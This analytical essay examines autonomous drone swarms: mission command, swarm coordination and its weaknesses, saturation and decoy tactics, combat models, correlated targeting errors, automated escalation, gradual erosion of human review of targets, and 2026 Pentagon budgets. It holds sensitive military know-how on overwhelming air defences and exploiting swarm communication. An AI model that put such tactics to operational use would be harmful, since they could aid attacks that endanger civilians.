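Some researchers think that requiring approval of each target is the wrong standard. *Meaningful Human Command* argues that "control" implies micromanagement and that people should command autonomous systems instead. Its model is mission command, in which a leader sets the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The British Army's team similarly compared briefing a swarm to giving orders to a soldier. No officer approves every shot a platoon fires, so it may seem inconsistent to require such approval for drones.

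The analogy is weakest where mission command relies on understanding. A soldier ordered to attack trucks on a road can see that one is full of children and hold fire, because the officer obviously didn't mean that one. Software that recognises trucks may not distinguish that truck from the others. *Meaningful Human Command* itself concludes that machines meet several of mission command's principles only in some contexts. Unlike the soldier, a drone also can't answer for a bad decision.

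A commander can make up for some of this by setting narrower limits for drones than for soldiers. For example, the commander might check that no civilians are using a stretch of road, then approve attacks there on one type of military vehicle for ten minutes. The commander would still be judging the situation, although not each target. Approving attacks on "vehicles" anywhere in a district until nightfall takes just as long but involves much less judgment, because the commander can't foresee what the drones will meet.

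The limits also have to stay fixed after the commander approves them. The features the Pentagon wanted for the Swarm Forge event in June included the ability to change, during a mission, what the drones look for and the confidence level the software must reach. Suppose an officer approves attacks on anything the software rates as at least 90 percent likely to be a tank. If someone, or the software itself, then lowers the threshold to 70 percent, the drones can attack objects the officer's approval did not cover.

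## What models say large swarms would add

Nobody has yet fought with a coordinated swarm of hundreds of drones, so claims about what one could do rest mostly on calculations and simulations. An army can improve an attack by sending more drones or by letting its drones coordinate. Real attacks mix the two effects, but a modeler can vary one while holding the other constant.

### How a distributed swarm coordinates

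In a distributed swarm, every drone keeps its own copy of a shared list of the objects found so far, when a drone last detected each one, and which drone has taken which task. Every second or so, each drone sends its latest changes to the drones within radio range, which pass them on. If two entries conflict, the newer one replaces the older. No drone needs a link to all the others, but reports take time to cross the swarm. If a report of a tank needs 50 hops of a tenth of a second each, it reaches the last drone five seconds late, and at 30 kilometres an hour the tank has moved about 40 metres.

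A common way to divide tasks is an auction. Each drone bids on each task, for example with the distance it would have to fly, and the lowest bid wins. Neighbouring drones compare their records of the winning bids until they match. Auctions are quick but don't always find the best division. Suppose a bridge and a crossroads both need watching. Drone A is one kilometre from the bridge and two from the crossroads, while drone B is two kilometres from the bridge and five from the crossroads. A makes the lowest bid and gets the bridge, so B flies to the crossroads and together they cover six kilometres, although swapping tasks would reduce that to four.

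The drones send each other a regular signal to detect losses. If one stays silent for too long, the others treat it as lost and auction its tasks again. But jamming also silences drones, so a short time limit makes the swarm reassign tasks that jammed drones are still doing. A longer limit reduces this error but leaves the tasks of lost drones undone for longer.

Jamming can also split a swarm into two groups that each treat the other as lost, so both do the same work. Data centres avoid this by letting only a group with more than half the members change the plan. But if 500 drones split into two groups of 250, neither has the 251 members it needs, and both are stuck with the old plan. They can't wait long for the connection to return, as computers in a data centre can, because their batteries may last only 20 minutes.

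False messages are harder to deal with than missing ones. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) simulates eight drones mapping buildings together after an attacker has taken over one and made it pose as several. The captured drone's false reports can put errors into the shared map and leave parts of a building unexplored. Voting alone does not prevent this, because one captured drone posing as eight can outvote the seven honest ones.

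Drones that never communicate with each other don't have this weakness, as Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, points out.

### 500 drones and 500 targets

In the battle that Bates and Quick imagine between two forces of 500 drones, each Blue drone attacks a nearby enemy, while the Red drones coordinate so that each attacks a different target. A simplified version with 500 targets shows how much this coordination helps. It assumes that every drone arrives and destroys whatever it attacks, and that none gets a second try.

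If each drone picks a target at random, the chance that any one drone passes over a particular target is 499/500. The chance that all 500 pass it over is

(499/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Random choice leaves about 184 targets untouched and sends two or more drones to many others, while perfect assignment leaves none untouched. In Bates and Quick's model, Blue drones choose a nearby enemy rather than a random one, so the result would also depend on how the two forces were spread out.

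Extra drones can make up for the lack of coordination, but each one added destroys fewer targets on average than the one before. With 1,000 drones choosing at random, about 68 targets survive on average. It takes about 3,100 drones, more than six times the original force, to bring that average below one.

Perfect assignment has a smaller advantage over random choice if the drones are unreliable. If each drone has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, random choice leaves about 303 targets and perfect assignment leaves 250. The difference falls from 184 targets to 53.

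Coordination within small groups hardly helps if the groups can't communicate with each other. The table again assumes that drones never miss, and that each group avoids choosing the same target twice but picks from all 500 targets without knowing the other groups' choices.

| How the 500 drones choose | Targets left untouched, on average |
|---|---|
| Each drone alone | 184 |
| Groups of three | 183 |
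| Ten groups of 50 | 174 |
| Two groups of 250 | 125 |
| One group of 500 | 0 |

In Ukraine, the Swarmer software is usually used with groups of three drones. These groups may be useful for other reasons, such as saving the crew's time, but many of them side by side would not form one large swarm.

A planner who knows where the 500 targets are can also cover them all by assigning one to each drone before launch, so the drones don't need to communicate. Communication in flight helps only if something changes after launch, and even then the gain may be small. Suppose 500 drones are sent against 100 targets, five to each, and the defenders shoot down half of the drones at random. The chance that a target's five drones are all lost is about 1 in 32, so about three targets escape. A swarm that reassigned its 250 remaining drones would hit those three as well. The gain is much larger if the targets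 move or if the losses aren't random, for example because the defenders protect the most important targets best.

Bates and Quick also assume that Red's drones can still communicate with each other while the enemy jams their links to headquarters. This is plausible, since a radio can pick out a nearby transmitter more easily than a distant one. But a jammer close to the drones could break the links between them too, and Red would then move up the table.

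*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real flights. It describes a contest between US military academies in which each team flew up to 25 drones with simulated weapons. Teams could send each drone after the nearest enemy or assign each drone a different enemy. Assigning different enemies worked better, but the number of drones was also a major factor in success.

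### Searching while losing vehicles

The strongest published case for communication comes from a search rather than an attack. Clark and colleagues, most of them at the Naval Postgraduate School, simulated 4 to 20 underwater vehicles searching an area with sonar. Each vehicle searches its own section, and some are lost at random. When a vehicle is lost, so is its data, and its section counts as unsearched. In a second version, neighbouring vehicles exchange data where their sections meet, and the survivors take over the lost vehicles' work.

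Millions of runs showed that the results depended mainly on one quantity, which Clark and colleagues call the effective size of the swarm:

effective size = number of vehicles × speed × sonar range / (loss rate × area)

With communication, the formula uses the number of vehicles minus one. To cover 20 percent of the area, vehicles that couldn't communicate needed about three times the effective size of those that could. To cover 80 percent, they needed about ten times the effective size, which means roughly ten times as many vehicles, or vehicles lost a tenth as often. As with the 500 drones, greater numbers are a fair substitute for coordination when an incomplete result is good enough, but a nearly complete result takes many more vehicles.

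The factor of ten is probably a best case. The model assumes that news of a loss reaches every vehicle at once, and it leaves out delays and lost messages.

Better planning can also reduce the number of drones needed. In another simulation, ten defending drones had to catch attackers that were scattering. Assigning the nearest defender to the most urgent attacker, and so on down the list, used all ten. Software that calculated the best routes needed only five, though Clark and colleagues warn that the calculation might be too slow for a real engagement.

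### Saturation

Saturation means sending more threats at a defence at once than it can handle. In the simplest model, a defence can stop 20 drones at once and then needs time to recover. It would stop all 30 drones if they came in three waves of ten, but ten would get through if they all arrived together. Arriving together requires a timetable, as in Russia's salvos, but no communication between the drones.

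Decoys exploit the same limit. Suppose 18 armed drones attack this defence, which stops them all. If the attacker adds 12 decoys that the defenders can't distinguish from armed drones, ten of the 30 get through, of which six on average are armed. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the price of a Russian Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000, so the 12 would cost at most $36,000, less than its estimate for one Shahed. About 40 percent of the 5,131 drones Russia launched in December 2025 were decoys, according to Anokhin (2026) in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*.

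The model depends on the defence having a fixed limit. A defence that stopped 90 percent of incoming drones would let three of the 30 through whether they arrived together or in waves. Ukraine's air defence as a whole looks more like one that stops a fixed percentage. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia's launches rose from about 130 a week before September 2024 to about 1,100 at their peak six months later, while hits rose nearly tenfold to about 110 a week. Hits therefore rose only slightly faster than launches, but they would have risen much faster if the defence had a fixed limit.

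More recent figures show the same pattern. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces stopped 89 percent of the 6,583 drones they detected in April 2026, and nearly 92 percent of the 700 that Russia launched on 1 April, according to UNITED24 Media. Russia launched a record 7,503 in May, but the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that fewer got through because interception rates had improved.

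This doesn't disprove saturation, because the drones were spread over a large country and many hours. A single power station may still have faced more than its defences could stop. Even with a steady interception rate, many more drones can get through on some days than on others. At least 56 got through on 1 April, compared with an average of 24 a day that month.

Mass attacks can also wear down a defence over weeks instead of overwhelming it in a minute. CSIS estimates that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, while one interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand. At those prices, Russia could lose more than 75 percent of its drones and still drain Ukraine's stock of interceptors. Ukraine uses the same tactic against Russia. Associated Press' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported that Russia claimed to have intercepted 1,336 drones in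 one attack in November 2026, its highest claim of the war. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) reported that the attack kept Russian air defences busy for hours and that some drones got through.

### Simulated attacks on a ship and a base

In *UAV Swarm Attack* (2012), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues simulated eight explosive drones attacking a US destroyer on its way into port. Four were Harpys and four were remotely piloted. They arrived together but didn't coordinate in any other way. The ship could first detect them a kilometre away, about 14 seconds before impact. It defended itself only with guns, partly because its missiles would have endangered civilians nearby.

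Over 500 runs, an average of 3.82 of the eight drones hit the ship. With ten drones the average was 5.4, so the two extra drones added about 1.6 hits, close to the two expected under the simple model, in which every drone beyond the limit gets through. More rapid-fire guns cut the average for eight drones to 2.50, jamming the remotely piloted ones as well cut it to 1.56, and adding decoys for the Harpys cut it to 1.12. The students used unclassified placeholder values for the ship's abilities, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

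*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. In a simulated attack on a protected site, the defenders intercepted all ten attackers before any broke in. But this was one illustrative run, and the attackers followed fixed patterns of movement while the defenders kept working out which ones to intercept.

Neither simulation lets the attackers share information or change their plan, so the results can't show what a coordinated swarm would add. They do show what several drones can do by arriving together and how well a defence can do against them.

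### Lanchester's square law

A well-known argument for large forces comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who modelled battles during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the result in a few lines. Suppose R red units fight G green ones, and each red unit destroys r enemies per minute while each green unit destroys g. The two sides then shrink at the rates

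dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

rR² − gG² = constant.

A side's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, but only in proportion to the quality of each unit. If 500 drones fight 400 equally good ones to the end, the larger side wins with √(500² − 400²) = 300 left. It loses only 200 because it has more weapons firing, and fewer enemy drones are left to fire back as the fight goes on. A side with half as many units as its enemy needs each one to be four times as effective to hold out.

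Lanchester's square law may not apply to drone swarms. It assumes that all the units on both sides mix and fight at once, but in a large swarm the drones at the back may have no enemy within range. It also assumes that a unit keeps destroying enemies until it is destroyed, while a drone that explodes on impact destroys at most one. If 500 such drones meet 400 and they trade one for one, 100 are left, instead of the 300 expected under the square law. This result follows Lanchester's linear law, which *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes as a series of duels. The square law also may not fit an attack on a power station, because the attacking drones are not mainly fighting other drones.

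The equations also count every shot as useful. Drones that choose targets independently waste many of their attacks by hitting the same targets, so coordination would bring a swarm's performance closer to the square law's prediction but not beyond it.

Even where a model's assumptions fit, chance can make its predictions wrong. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that random effects have made simulations of particular historical battles differ from what happened.

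Clark and colleagues tested something similar with simulated drones that could fire repeatedly. Doubling the attackers' rate of fire had the same effect as having about 1.5 times as many attackers. The square law predicts 1.4, which is close, but these drones had the kind of weapons the law assumes.

### When two swarms meet

The square law failed to predict the outcome of one battle in the same simulations. Forty attacking drones met 40 defending ones with identical weapons and flight characteristics, so the law predicted a draw. The two sides differed only in how they steered. The attackers steered around the defenders, while the defenders flew straight at the attackers. The attackers spread out and flew past, the defenders chased them, and the attackers destroyed every defender and the site they were protecting. Clark and colleagues say this advantage was hard to foresee without running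 the simulation.

In a war, neither army would have the other's software. Each army could test its swarm against a copy of itself or a guess at the enemy's rules, and a small error in the guess might reverse the result.

Two swarms could also start a fight that nobody ordered. In an invented example, two swarms patrol opposite sides of a border, each programmed to keep one more drone there than the other side has. A single drone straying forward would set off a build-up, even though the rule looks cautious from either side. The other swarm would send two drones, the first would increase its number to three, and so on. If each reaction took five seconds, one side would have 100 drones at the border in just over eight minutes, probably before the two governments had spoken. A limit on the number of drones would stop the build-up, but the designers would have to foresee the problem to include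 one.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

If each of 100 drones has a 1 percent chance of misidentifying its target, and the errors are independent, there will be an average of one error per attack. An attack has a 37 percent chance of no errors and less than half a percent chance of five or more. If instead all the drones share a flaw, and the conditions that trigger it occur in one attack out of 100, the average is the same, but 99 attacks have no errors and in the other all 100 drones misidentify their targets.

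An official who looked only at the average would rate these swarms as equally safe. Testing could also mislead. In 100 trial attacks, drones with independent errors would make about 100 mistakes, which testers would almost certainly notice. The swarm with the shared flaw would have a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes in all 100 attacks.

Real drones would fall somewhere in between. Running the same recognition software makes their errors more alike, whether or not they communicate. Errors can also spread when drones share information, because one drone can label a bus as a troop carrier and the rest can accept the label. Kallenborn warns that inaccurate information passed between drones may lead to "collective mistakes".

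Sharing can also prevent errors. If two drones have to identify an object separately before either attacks, each is wrong 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. But two drones with the same software, looking at the same bus from the same side, would probably make the same mistake. Different viewpoints, sensors or software would make the second check more useful.

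### Could a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

Kallenborn argues that armed swarms that move and choose targets without a person should count as weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He considers three features that set weapons of mass destruction apart: the amount of harm they do, their inability to spare civilians, and unusual ways of killing such as disease or radiation. In his view these swarms have the first two, because an army could make them as large as it liked and current software couldn't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. They lack the third, since they kill with ordinary explosives and bullets.

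If these swarms were labeled weapons of mass destruction, the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty would prohibit placing them in orbit or on the ocean floor, because neither treaty defines the term. The label could also change opinion about going to war. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17 percent supported US military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 percent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons.

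As it stands, his argument about harm would also apply to weapons that aren't autonomous. He says that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass almost any threshold for mass casualties, but so would 10,000 crewed bombers, and he rejects a definition of mass destruction loose enough to cover handguns and tanks. A better version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom he quotes as saying that "you can launch as many as you want". Killing thousands of people with rifles takes many people willing to shoot, but with autonomous drones it might take only a few, because nobody has to supervise each one.

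Payload, range and cost all limit such an attack. The V2U, the Russian drone that probably selects its own targets, carries at most three kilograms of explosive. Ten thousand of them would carry up to 30 tonnes of explosive, with about one five-hundredth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison understates the danger somewhat, since small charges aimed at individual people kill more per kilogram than one large explosion. But the smallest and cheapest drones fly for only about 20 minutes, so someone would have to release thousands of them near the victims. Drones like the Shahed can cross a country, but at the prices CSIS gives, 10,000 would cost $200 million to $500 million, which is affordable for a government but not for most terrorist groups.

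The war in Ukraine offers a rough check on Kallenborn's example. In April and May 2026 Russia sent about 14,000 drones, including decoys, against Ukraine, more than in the example. Yet all the weapons used in nearly five years of war have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, according to the Associated Press, while Kallenborn gives a figure of 70,000 to 126,000 civilians killed at Hiroshima alone. The check is limited because most of these drones flew to fixed places and many people had time to take shelter. A swarm that searched for people could kill far more per drone.

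Defences are another difference. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, and lists nets, machine guns, lasers and jamming among the options. High-power microwaves, which damage electronics, can hit many drones at once. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that they should be the last line of defence, after other systems "thin the herd". Microwave weapons have no fixed limit of 20 targets, so adding drones is less useful against them, especially if the drones fly close together. The US Army and Air Force had deployed two microwave systems by September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). But CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025), which Pettyjohn co-wrote, judged that US counter-drone efforts lacked scale and urgency.

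Kallenborn accepts that swarms are a poor deterrent compared with nuclear weapons, because an enemy with a range of defences might expect to stop them. These defences are less reassuring for civilians, because a crowd in a city square doesn't have the guns and jammers that a warship can carry.

Kallenborn's claim about sparing civilians is also weaker for swarms than for other weapons of mass destruction. Nerve gas can't distinguish soldiers from children, however carefully an army uses it. He concedes that a swarm might spare civilians if its software improved or if its users confined it to attacking warships on the open sea. Whether a swarm counted as a weapon of mass destruction would therefore depend partly on its software and orders, which inspectors can't easily check.

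This argument doesn't depend on communication between the drones. Ten thousand drones that each attacked any person they detected would be almost as deadly without it. They would waste some attacks on the same people, but an attacker can make up for much of that by sending more drones, as the 500-drone example shows. Kallenborn comes close to saying that communication is unnecessary when he writes that any autonomous weapon capable of causing mass casualties could qualify. A treaty based on his reasoning should therefore cover large numbers of autonomous weapons that target people, whether or not they form a swarm. Otherwise, a government could avoid it by switching off the links between its drones.

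## Why analysts expect gradual change and why some disagree

The models in the previous section compare finished swarms with uncoordinated drones, but they don't show how quickly an army could move from one to the other. Forecasters disagree about this partly because "sudden" can describe two things: a technology that engineers couldn't build last year but can build now, or the effect of a small technical change that makes a large difference in battle or in who decides what to attack. For example, removing the modem from Russia's V2U drone needed no new technology, but it meant that no operator could choose the drone's target in flight.

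### Old weapons with better parts

Horowitz imagines a next-generation air-to-air missile used where jamming has cut all communications. A commander authorises the attack and a pilot launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker and uses computer vision to find a target. Nobody can call it back. Horowitz points out that nearly all of this is true of today's radar-guided missiles, and that the only difference is a smarter seeker. If most new weapons are like this, autonomy will grow one function at a time. Paul Scharre's three dimensions of autonomy (the machine's intelligence, its task and its relationship with a person) fit this view, since each can change without the others.

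The possible effects in this example are less reassuring. A pilot with a smarter seeker might start launching missiles with no particular aircraft in mind, leaving the machine to choose the target.

The parts also tend to come from civilian products that improve year by year. Robert Tollast's commentary for RUSI starts in the mid-2000s, with compact consumer cameras that could recognise objects, such as the Canon IXUS 75. Hobbyists and researchers then improved free software for flying and landing drones. In 2015 a new method of detecting objects in images, called YOLO, more than doubled the speed of detection. The same year the chip company Nvidia released the TX1, a computer small enough to run such software on board a drone. The Perdix drones carried TX1 chips in 2016. Nvidia's latest equivalents process almost ten times as much data, an average increase of roughly a quarter each year.

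Armies adopted autonomy more slowly than engineers developed it. Drones that used machine vision to hunt other drones appeared in demonstrations nearly a decade before Ukraine used them in war.

Steady progress in components can still produce a sudden change in how an army uses them. Tollast writes that cameras, processors and laser sensors have become cheap enough to treat as ammunition. An army that would once have hesitated to put a good computer on a drone that explodes can now put one on every drone.

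### Enemies adapt

Suppose new guidance software raises one side's hits by half, and the enemy then puts up nets and jammers that stop a third of them. The number of hits returns to its original level (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). Both sides have changed a great deal, but the front line may not have moved. Defences of this kind are the basis for Kallenborn's doubts about swarms as a deterrent.

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, drew a similar lesson from Ukraine. In a speech quoted in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he said that no single type of drone wins wars and that what counts is a system built "to adapt".

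This argument is stronger for long wars than for short ones. If the defence needs six months to catch up, the first army to field a new weapon gets six months of extra hits. That may matter little in a war that has gone on for nearly five years, but a war over an island could end before the defence catches up.

### Tests, connections and purchases

Commanders are unlikely to rely on a weapon until tests have shown what it does. Horowitz expects autonomy to arrive first where such tests are easiest. It is simpler to show that software can recognise an enemy ship or aircraft than that it can judge whether a particular person is a combatant. He also thinks the Pentagon's reviews can speed up adoption, because troops are more willing to use a weapon that has passed them.

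But he blames part of the delay on a mistaken belief among many officials that Directive 3000.09 banned autonomous weapons. One clear memo could end that kind of delay, but not a delay caused by immature software.

New machines must also work with old ones. Bondar and Mande write in a paper for CSIS that the developers of Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, connected modern drones and sensors first and added links to older NATO systems later. The United States has mostly done the reverse, and the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines are each building their own network. In May 2026 the Army held a hackathon in Colorado to get its suppliers' products to exchange data. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs the Pentagon's drone development group, described a smaller version of the problem in Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*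 (2026). A special forces unit he visited was using six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills.

Militaries also have to buy the machines and teach people to fight with them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises slow procurement of new technology and the "slow and incomplete application" of recent wars' lessons to training and doctrine. According to Defense One (2026), Replicator, a Pentagon programme announced in 2023 to field vast numbers of cheap drones, had stalled by 2025, and the department dissolved it that year.

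Tollast says Britain has hesitated for a different reason, the fear that any drone it buys will soon be obsolete. That fear can always justify waiting another year. He recommends buying drones that new software can keep up to date. If armies follow that advice, slow purchasing will no longer guarantee slow change, because an update could give thousands of drones a new ability overnight.

### Would a swarm defeat what came before?

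Bates and Quick expect abrupt change. They argue that each new stage of warfare defeats the one before it instead of just improving on it. Organised masses of troops defeated unstructured fighting, and manoeuvre then defeated mass by striking weak points. In their view, large numbers of cheap drones only combine mass and manoeuvre without putting people at risk, while a distributed swarm would be the next stage. The first force to have one could overwhelm opponents who had not planned for it.

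Bates and Quick write that swarming is "right around the corner technologically" and mainly lacks a buyer who asks for it. They don't predict a sudden invention. All 25 Army officers and civilian specialists they interviewed for the article blamed limited bandwidth, which Bates and Quick consider a different problem.

Their history is too tidy to be strong evidence. Tanks first fought in 1916, but German armoured divisions didn't show what fast mechanised manoeuvre could do until 1940, in France, so one of their own stages took 24 years to arrive. They also observe that crude tools have lately become more effective against expensive ones, which is hard to reconcile with a sequence in which each stage beats the last. The calculations about 500 drones are better evidence, but they suggest a large advantage only when the drones are reliable, stay in contact and must hit nearly everything.

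Bondar and Mande make a similar prediction about software that directs many machines. They compare the advantage of building it first to the advantage of building the first nuclear weapon, which they believe lasted a generation. But the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. Delta, their main example of such software, grew gradually, and Russia is already building an equivalent.

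### When approval becomes too slow

Bondar and Mande also argue that people will not be able to keep up with the amount of data and the pace of decisions in future wars. Even if the pace rises slowly, the effect can be abrupt. Suppose targets arrive at random moments and queue for review by one officer, who needs exactly 10 seconds for each and so can handle six a minute.

| Targets per minute | Average wait before review begins |
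|---|---|
| 3 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 25 seconds |
| 5.9 | nearly 5 minutes |
| 7 | keeps growing |

An increase from three targets a minute to five adds 20 seconds. An increase from five to seven overloads the system, because the list then grows by one target every minute for as long as the attack lasts. A commander watching the first change would have little warning of the second.

The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to fire automatically for decades, but automatic firing did not spread to most other weapons, whose targets are less distinctive. The move to automatic firing would matter more for drones that hunt vehicles, because an officer's review does more to prevent mistakes with those weapons.

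### Escalation between automated forces

If both sides respond automatically, a small incident could escalate before anyone understands it, as with the two border swarms in the previous section. Scharre has compared the danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive share prices down and back up within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but two armies have no equivalent authority that can stop them both.

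Whether an incident grows depends on how strongly each side answers the other. Suppose one drone fires by mistake, and each side replies to every volley with 0.8 times as many shots on average. The volleys shrink, and the exchange ends after about five shots. If each side instead replies with 1.2 times as many, the twentieth reply is 38 shots and the total reaches 225, which takes just over three minutes at 10 seconds per reply. A modest change in both sides' settings can therefore turn a brief exchange into a battle, and neither army would know the other's setting.

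Fast automated rules on both sides are enough to create this danger, even without distributed swarms or advanced AI. It arises only if both sides let their machines fire without human approval and shoot back when another machine fires. Requiring a person to order any second volley would interrupt the sequence. There seems to be no well-documented case of automated weapons starting a fight with each other in this way, so the argument rests on analogy and arithmetic.

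### Rapid progress in general AI

Horowitz ties his preference for "cleaner" battlefields to current AI technology and allows that a large enough advance would change what is possible. Someone who expects such an advance soon could accept his reasoning and still forecast sudden change.

Tollast writes that many drones already carry a camera and a processor, and he expects current processors to remain useful for years. Better software could therefore spread without new hardware, at least among drones whose processors can run it.

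Bates and Quick's objection still applies to swarms, because even intelligent drones have to agree on a shared picture of the situation. AI could perhaps help engineers design a way to do this, but it can't make a jammed radio work. General AI might therefore bring a jump in what one drone can recognise and decide long before it brings one in how 500 drones coordinate.

| Reason to expect a break | Sudden technology? | Sudden effects? |
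|---|---|---|
| Swarms defeat earlier ways of fighting | Not necessarily, since the methods exist | Yes, for whoever has one first |
| Human approval becomes too slow | No | Yes, once targets outpace reviewers |
| Automated forces escalate | No | Yes, within minutes |
| General AI improves rapidly | Yes | Possibly, if testing and purchasing keep up |

Some writers think an abrupt change has already happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the reported drone killings near Bakhmut began "a new regime of violence" that existing law fails to capture. The legal claim could be right even though ten quadcopters with recognition software were not a major technical advance. But it relies on a test whose reported deaths nobody has confirmed.

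### Losing control without deciding to

Gradual change can also lead to an outcome that nobody chose. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes judging each target, and every three weeks an update cuts that time by a fifth. One update highlights vehicles, another hides those that look like wrecks, and another puts the approval button beside the picture. After 20 updates, a little over a year later, the officer spends about seven seconds on each target. Each update had a sensible purpose, but nobody discussed whether seven seconds was enough.

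Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review for a substantial change. One large change is more likely to trigger that review than 20 small ones, especially if officials compare each version only with the one before.

A government can still set a limit at any point. If a rule required that an officer have at least a minute for each target, the eleventh update in this example would break it. Officials could also compare every new version with the last one that passed a full review. Horowitz's defence of the directive similarly relies on the idea that policy can both permit autonomy and limit it. Drift isn't inevitable either, since the buyers of South Korea's sentry gun asked for a person to stay involved.

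However, war creates pressure to loosen limits on autonomy. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Bondar and Mande, who want faster adoption, describe the same pressure, arguing that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement. Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets, but Ukraine has tested drones that choose targets themselves.

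Another difficulty is that a weapon can change many times between reviews of the directive. President Trump's June memorandum orders a yearly review, and a weapon updated every three weeks would go through 17 versions in that time. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that the United Nations and the Red Cross warned in 2026 that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans. Such a line helps only if someone is responsible for noticing when a series of small changes has crossed it.

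### The $54 billion request

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that absorbed Replicator. DAWG had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest yearly increase for any defence programme or office.

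The increase to about 240 times the old budget is partly due to bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. A fairer comparison is between the total amounts the Pentagon sought each year for drones and defences against them. According to figures in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), that total was $16.5 billion for 2026 and about $74.6 billion for 2027. It therefore rose to about four and a half times the earlier amount, which is still an enormous increase, although the categories may not match exactly between the two years.

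The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name, divides up $53.6 billion of the request.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones and encouraging manufacturers | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defending against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 | 8% |
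| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.3 | 8% |

More than 90% of the money would go to machines, defences, supplies and people, which are what an army buys to expand a capability it already understands. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, likewise said the spending on drones and counter-drone weapons was all going into "existing systems and technologies".

The $4.5 billion for collaboration is harder to interpret. It is about 20 times the group's total 2026 budget, and software can change a great deal for relatively little money. But the public description mentions control layers, interfaces and tasking by intent, in which a person states a goal and the machines work out the details. The Pentagon doesn't publicly request a swarm that works without a central controller, which Bates and Quick wanted it to do, though the classified details might include such a request.

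The group may never receive most of this money. All but $1 billion of its request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. In *Coons*, Beinart (2026) reported on 23 November that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" to use it. The remaining $1 billion would be more than four times the group's 2026 budget but less than 2 percent of the plan. The Senate committee has proposed adding about $92 billion to the ordinary defence request, some of it for drones, so part of the plan could still be funded that way. The committee also notes that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it.

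### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, but in early December it was still a plan. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Under a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, the team is to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January, so that the command can begin operating by 1 October 2027.

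Creating a new combatant command requires a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would let the Pentagon create a similar one, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. If Congress passes nothing, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the start-up money is also in doubt because it was supposed to come from the same reconciliation bill.

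The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers, which means scaling up. Its existence wouldn't show that the technology had advanced suddenly, and neither would its survival, because commands are hard to abolish. In an article carried by Common Dreams, Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said "entrenched interests" would want the Senate's version of the command to continue.

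The command could still make a later jump more likely. Slow purchasing, incompatible systems and outdated doctrine are among the best reasons to expect gradual change, and Hegseth wants the command to remove them. If it succeeds, a breakthrough in software would reach the troops sooner than Replicator's drones did.

### What would count against each view

Analysts who expect gradual change can always claim to have been right, because any large change can be divided into small steps afterward. To make their forecast testable, they need to say in advance how fast they expect the change to be. Suppose machines choose the target in 1 percent of drone strikes today. If that share doubled every year, it would reach half in between five and six years. Reaching half within a single year would be a jump by any reasonable standard, even if it happened through many small software updates.

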